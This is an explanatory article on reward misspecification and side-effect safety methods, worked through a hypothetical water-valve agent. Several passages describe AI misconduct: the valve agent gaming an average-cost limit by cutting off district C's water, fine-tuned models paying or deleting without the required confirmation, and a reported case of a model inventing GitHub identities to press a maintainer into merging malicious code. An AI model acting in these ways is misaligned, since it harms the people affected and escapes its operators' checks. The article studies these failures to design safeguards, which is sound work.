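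For the valves, suppose that one overseer counts the people with water, the baseline is to keep all three districts throttled, and ℓ is 1 in any hour when someone has no water. The value λ̄ is then 0.015, the threshold for closing C. With λ starting at zero, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the agent behaves as follows:

1. In the first hour it closes the whole town, and λ rises to 0.095.
2. For the next 17 hours everyone has water, while λ falls by 0.005 an hour.
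3. At λ = 0.010 the agent closes C, because the weight is below C's threshold but above those of A and B. This raises λ to 0.105.
4. After 19 hours of full service λ is back at 0.010, and the agent closes C again.

From then on, the method meets its 5% target exactly, but district C loses its water for one hour in every 20, or about 438 hours a year, while the other districts lose none.

The result would be worse if ℓ were the share of people without water. Closing C would then count as a harm of only 0.0625, so the agent could keep it closed about 80% of the time and still average 0.05.

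Limiting an average is especially unsuitable for preventing rare disasters. Suppose ℓ is 1 only in an hour when a closure causes a death. Most closures kill nobody, so they count as harmless and λ keeps falling. The agent then closes more valves until someone dies. The death raises λ by 0.095, but 19 hours without another death cancel the increase.

A stricter target slows this down but doesn't stop it. If α is one death in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, each hour without a death lowers λ by only 0.000001, and the effect of a death takes about eleven years to wear off. But the weight still rises only after somebody has died. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and for those they recommend using it alongside monitoring of individual actions.

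## Learning the missing costs and asking before acting

Every penalty and limit described so far requires someone to decide what counts as harm. A designer who forgot about the customers when writing the reward could easily forget them again when writing the penalty. Some methods therefore treat the reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants. When the reward doesn't make this clear, the agent can be cautious, look for more evidence in the water network, or ask. Other methods keep the agent's goal unchanged and check each command it gives.

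### The reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should take those situations into account when it interprets the reward. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and it later comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, but a reward that did would have produced the same behaviour on her test ground, which had no lava. The robot should therefore consider both rewards possible descriptions of what she wants.

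Suppose the designer of the leakage reward was thinking of a network in service, with every valve either open or throttled. In that network, an agent trained on −L throttles all the valves, and so does one trained on −L − N, because N is always zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability. They assume that a designer whose true reward is r* writes the reward r with

P(r | r*) ∝ exp(β × V*(r))

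V*(r) is the true reward an agent trained on r would earn in the situations the designer had in mind. The number β represents the designer's skill, and at β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, so someone who cares about customers can still write −L. The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

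P(r* | r) ∝ P(r | r*) × P(r*)

For the example network, with β = 1, the inference goes as follows:

1. Suppose the designer could have written either −L or +L. An agent trained on −L throttles the valves, so 45 m³ leaks each hour. An agent trained on +L opens them, and 90 m³ leaks.
2. The agent considers six possible true rewards. The designer wants leakage to be either low or high, and each person without water counts for −1, 0 or +1.
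3. A designer who wants low leakage is e⁴⁵ times as likely to write −L as +L, and the reverse holds for one who wants high leakage. Since the designer wrote −L, the agent can practically rule out the second kind.
4. That leaves −L − N, −L and −L + N. All three make the designer equally likely to write −L, so if they started out equally probable, each now has a probability of one third.

Wanting people to lose their water would be absurd, but the reward does not rule it out. Closing all the valves in a throttled network would change the hourly reward by −15,955, +45 or +16,045, depending on which of the three possibilities is true. The average is +45, the same as the leakage reward gives, so an agent that maximised the average would still cut off the town's water.

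Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of possible rewards and have the agent plan for the worst one. Closing the valves scores −15,955 in the worst case, so the agent leaves them throttled.

This caution depends on what the agent compares its plans with. The figures above use the throttled network, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind. That kind of comparison worked best in preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also tried comparing with the agent's starting state. Suppose the agent starts just after a repair, with district C still closed. Compared with that state, reopening C to throttled pressure adds 3 m³/h of leakage and gives 1,000 people water. Under −L + N that is a loss of 1,003, so the cautious agent would leave the hospital without water.

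Planning for the worst reward can also prevent repairs. If the sample includes a reward that counts an hour without water as more than 1.75 m³ of leakage, the agent won't repair district A. If it includes one above about 26 m³, the agent won't repair anything. These thresholds are the same as for a fixed penalty weight.

### Lava and other surprises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training squares were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test squares. When the robot could recognise each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sets of sensor readings matched in training but differed on some new squares, where one set indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sets indicated.

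A valve agent might hedge in a similar way. If the designer was thinking only of repairs, leakage and the number of cracks would fall together in every case the designer considered. Closing a valve reduces leakage but leaves the cracks, so an agent unsure which mattered would prefer a repair.

The hardest version gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. The method still worked when the reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. Both the cautious robot and one that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could drive into lava that the classifier had mistaken for a target. Software that labelled each district as "leaking" or "sound" could make a similar mistake, since a dry district would probably count as sound. The cautious robot assumed that the true reward was a weighted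 sum of the raw measurements, but the labels don't depend on the measurements so simply. It therefore had to find a sum that produced the same behaviour as the designer's reward, and also work out how uncertain that sum was.

A cautious agent also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A valve agent might likewise refuse to try a new way of mending pipes that doesn't interrupt supply. The researchers therefore expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

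The method can do real damage if the agent is wrong about what the designer had in mind. If it assumes that the designer had considered closed valves, it will reason that −L leads to a dry town and that a designer who cared about customers would have written −L − N instead. It would then conclude that dry taps are acceptable and close the valves with more confidence than before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a simple model of designers' mistakes, which doesn't include systematic errors such as always overlooking the customers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of them as evidence of what the designers want. This reduced the burden on designers and improved performance. One environment could be a day with a repair in progress, when the loss of supply is hard to overlook,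 but someone would have to think of including it.

### Evidence in the network itself

The leakage reward alone can't show whether customers count for −1, 0 or +1, but the network can. People have built pumps and treatment works and paid crews for decades to keep it under pressure, which would make no sense if they didn't want the water. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method that uses this kind of evidence:

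1. Take a possible reward and work out how a person with that reward would have acted before the agent arrived.
2. Calculate how likely those actions were to produce the state in which the agent finds the world.
3. Adjust the reward to make that state more likely, and repeat.

The method assumes that people usually choose the better action but choose almost at random when the actions are about equally good. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the state of the environment as an implicit choice. For instance, if nobody has walked on a carpet, a robot can infer that it should keep off it too.

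For the valves, suppose that every ten points of difference in reward multiply the odds of the better choice by e, or about 2.7. If operators cared only about leakage, closing all the valves would beat throttling them by 45 points. The odds would then be 90 to 1 in favour of closing, and the agent would have a 1 in 91 chance of finding the valves throttled. Under −L − N, operators would almost always keep the water on. Finding the valves throttled therefore multiplies the odds of −L − N relative to −L by about 91.

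The state of the network also gives a rough idea of how much supply matters. An open valve in district C suggests that an hour without water is worse than 0.015 m³ of leakage per person, since otherwise operators would have closed it. A mended pipe in district A suggests a value below 1.75 m³, because somebody accepted a four-hour closure for the repair. A fixed penalty weight works between these two values. Real operators may never have made this calculation, though.

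Shah and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives in small gridworlds. In each one, a woman named Alice had been acting before the robot arrived:

| What the robot had to do | Stated reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
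| Collect apples without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Passed | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passed |
| Do the same without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Penalizing any change made the robot break the train immediately to stop it from moving. In the apple task, the stated reward was always zero, and the robot inferred its job from two apples in a basket.

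In the last task, the vase was so far from Alice's route that she would never have broken it, whether or not she cared about it. The method therefore learned nothing about the vase, and the robot walked through it. The method passed when it treated Alice's starting point as unknown, because some of her possible routes then went past the vase. The same problem could appear in the network. If closing C's valve used to mean digging up the road, operators may have left it open for convenience, and an agent with a new motorised valve couldn't infer much from that.

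A valve's position is also weaker evidence of what people want than an intact vase is. A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one reflects everything people have done since it was put there. Operators can reopen a valve within the hour, so its position reflects only their latest choice. In a town that rations water on alternate days, an agent that starts work on a day when a district's water is off might infer that people want the district dry.

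The leaks are part of the state too, so if the agent assumes that operators have had decades to mend the pipes, it may conclude that they don't mind leakage. Shah and colleagues saw the same problem with the apples. When the method assumed that Alice had collected only two in 100 steps, it inferred that she hardly wanted any. They add the stated reward, multiplied by λ, to the inferred one, so the designer still has to choose a weight. They suggest that the robot could instead report any conflict between the two rewards and ask.

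These experiments gave the method a perfect model of how the world changes. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the new method reproduced a skill from a single state produced by an optimal policy for that skill. The state of a water network, however, results from the work of many people with limited budgets and different aims.

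### Choosing what to ask

A person would soon lose patience with an agent that asked about every side effect it wasn't sure of. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), work out which questions are worth asking. They sort the features of the world into *free* (the agent knows it may change them), *locked* (it knows it must not) and *unknown*. The agent treats unknown features as locked until someone gives it permission to change them.

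To find useful questions, the agent works out its best plan under every possible set of answers. A feature is relevant if at least one of these plans would change it. Suppose the unknown features are the water supply in each of the three districts and the town's street lights. The agent would cut off any district it had permission to cut off, so all three supplies are relevant. None of its plans would change the street lights, so it never asks about them.

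A repair interrupts supply for only four hours, so a single yes or no about changing supply isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues call a feature *revertible* if the agent may change it but must change it back by the end. The agent can therefore ask two questions about each district, one about a temporary closure and one about a permanent one.

If it can ask only one, it picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. For each question, it finds the circumstances in which a different question would have helped most and calculates how much it would lose. The next table gives the hourly savings compared with a throttled network and ignores the few hours of the repair itself:

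| Question | Saving if the answer is yes (m³/h) | Maximum regret (m³/h) | When this regret occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May B lose its water for four hours? | 16 | 15 | The answer is no, but the agent could have closed C for good |
| May B lose its water for good? | 20 | 16 | The answer is no, but a repair in B would have been acceptable |
| Either question about A or C | 8 to 15 | 20 | The answer is no, but the agent could have closed B for good |

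So the agent should ask, "May district B be without water for up to four hours, if the supply then returns?" If the answer is yes, the agent may repair the pipes but must reopen the valve. Zhang and colleagues found a similar preference in a task with a door and a carpet. Their agent didn't ask whether it could leave the door open, because closing it took only one extra step.

The agent chooses district B based only on leakage, so the person who answers its question has to know who lives there and what they use the water for. The wording of the question also matters. If the agent describes the world in terms of valve positions, it will ask whether it may close valve B, and an operator who assumes the closure is for a repair might say yes.

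Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The robot didn't know which carpets it could walk on, but it could ask one question about several of them before setting off. In every case where they could check all possible questions, the algorithm found one with the smallest maximum regret. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the question covered only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

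The valve agent can always fall back on throttling, but some agents start without a plan they know is acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions an agent can ask to find an acceptable plan or show that none exists. In one of their examples, every plan changes one particular feature and also one of two others. A repair would fit this pattern if it always interrupted district B and also required the agent either to drain the tank or to lower the pressure in C. If the probability of permission is 50% for B and 60% for each of the others, asking about B first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out every plan. Asking about the most likely permission first takes 2.24. However, the agent needs to know these probabilities in advance.

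Questions could still become a burden in a real network, since two for each of 300 districts makes 600. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking only once about features that are certain to have the same answer. A single question about "any district" would save a lot of time, but it would treat the hospital like everyone else.

The agent is dangerous when its description of the world leaves out features that matter. If that description doesn't include water quality, the agent can send people dirty water after a repair and never ask about it. Badly chosen questions don't create this danger, since the agent won't change a feature in its description unless it knows it has permission.

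### Interlocks and shields

An *interlock* blocks an action unless some condition holds, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. An interlock on district C's valve could keep the valve open until a water tanker had connected to the hospital. A *shield* does the same in software, checking each command the agent sends to the valves and blocking the forbidden ones. It applies to every command, unlike the limits on expected cost in the previous section, which apply to an average.

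For the example network, a shield could have these rules:

1. Let the agent move any valve between open and throttled.
2. Refuse to close a valve unless a crew is ready to start work and no other district is closed.
3. Reopen the valve after four hours, and refuse to close it again for a year.

These rules allow all three repairs and prevent permanent closures. But the third rule could flood the trench if a repair took longer than planned, so the crew would need an override.

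Checking commands one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. In a larger network, an agent that couldn't close C's valve might switch off the pumps that supply C. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, first compute whole strategies that are safe, then confine the agent's exploration to them while it learns, so it can still find the best of the safe strategies. For the valves, the safety condition would apply to the pressure in each district, and the company would need a model that predicts how the pumps and valves affect that pressure.

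An opinion article in GeekWire argues for this kind of boundary and compares it to a circuit breaker, which cuts the current whatever caused the surge. The article objects to relying on an agent's good values because failing "almost never" isn't good enough when an agent acts very often. If a valve agent sent each of 300 valves one command an hour and 99.9% of its commands were acceptable, it would still send about 2,600 unacceptable ones a year.

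The comparison with a circuit breaker is imperfect here because a tripped breaker cuts the power, which is usually safe, whereas cutting off the water is itself the harm. A shield that loses contact with its sensors should normally leave the delivery valves open, but during a burst it may need to close one.

The reward also stays the same behind a shield, so the agent keeps its incentive to find whatever the rules don't cover.

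### Tools that declare their effects

Writing separate rules for every valve, pump and crew would take a long time. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, instead give each tool one of four types and attach a rule to the type. Their test environment, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant and an online shop, but the types also fit a water network:

| Type | Meaning | Example in the water network | Rule |
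|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its inputs | Converting pressure into expected leakage | Don't use it if the result is already known |
| Read | Looks at the world without changing it | Reading a flow meter | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Throttling a valve | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Closing a valve | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

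Kovalenko and Redchych class an action as destructive, rather than as a write, if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They separate the two types "by consequence, not by mechanism", so sending an email is destructive because people will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Closing a delivery valve would also count as destructive, even if the agent can reopen it within the hour, because it affects everyone behind the valve and reopening it doesn't give them back the time without water. Relative reachability and attainable utility barely penalised closure because they depended only on whether the agent could reverse it.

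Each tool has a single type, so the designer should provide separate tools for throttling and closing valves. If one tool did both, the agent would have to ask before every small adjustment. Reopening a valve also affects people, so under a strict reading of the scheme, the agent would have to ask before doing that too, and a district would stay without water after a repair until someone confirmed. One confirmation could cover both the closure and the reopening.

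Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small language models on correct examples of office work. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 53% of the office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. One trained version completed 99% and made no such calls. On unfamiliar kinds of office task, success rose from 52% to 81%.

They then tested the models on 547 tasks in the online shop, whose tools had not appeared in training:

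| Model | Success before training | Success after training | Unconfirmed destructive calls before | Unconfirmed destructive calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 83% | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13% | 54% | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 8% | 35% | 2 | 39 |

The models became better at the shop's tasks but worse at asking first. Part of the increase in acting without asking may come from the models doing more, since the last three completed few tasks before training. That can't explain much of the change in Qwen3-4B, which was already fairly capable. Its success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the training data, and the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks.

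Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had learned to associate confirmation with the names of the office tools, because the tool descriptions left out the types. They trained another version with the types in the descriptions and different names for some tools. It made 19 unconfirmed calls instead of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve made 64 unconfirmed calls.

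An agent that had learned to ask before deleting a calendar event might therefore close a valve without asking. None of these models has more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at applying the habit to new kinds of action. Even so, a shield that holds every destructive command until someone confirms it would be safer than relying on the agent to ask. Kovalenko and Redchych mention a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. For the valves, such a guard would also have to check whether the consequences of an action can be reversed, or it would allow the closure.

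### When the operator shares the leakage target

In EffectWorld, a scripted user confirms every proposal it recognises, including proposals to act on the wrong item, and the benchmark counts those actions as confirmed. An operator with a bonus for low leakage might not be much stricter, because a proposal to close district C with a reported saving of 15 m³/h would look good by the operator's own target.

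Confirmation can still help if the operator hasn't thought about the customers. The request would have to include a warning that 1,000 people and a hospital will have no water until someone reopens the valve. An agent that tracks only leakage can't supply this information, so the designer would need to put it in the tool's description.

If the operator knows about the customers and approves anyway, the request only creates a record of who decided. A regulator could use that record later, but the hospital would already have lost its water. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of social alignment, because the agent is doing what its operator wants at other people's expense.

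People can also be pressured into approving an action. The GeekWire article describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to the article, the UK's AI Security Institute considered the incident a narrow escape that depended on human vigilance. An operator with a reason to approve would be a weaker safeguard than that maintainer.

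The company could give the decision to someone who would bear the consequences, such as the hospital's duty manager for closures in district C. But the manager would have the opposite bias, because the hospital would suffer the interruption while the company kept most of the savings. The manager might refuse even a four-hour repair that was well worth doing. A reasonable compromise would let the hospital choose the night of the repair but not postpone it indefinitely.
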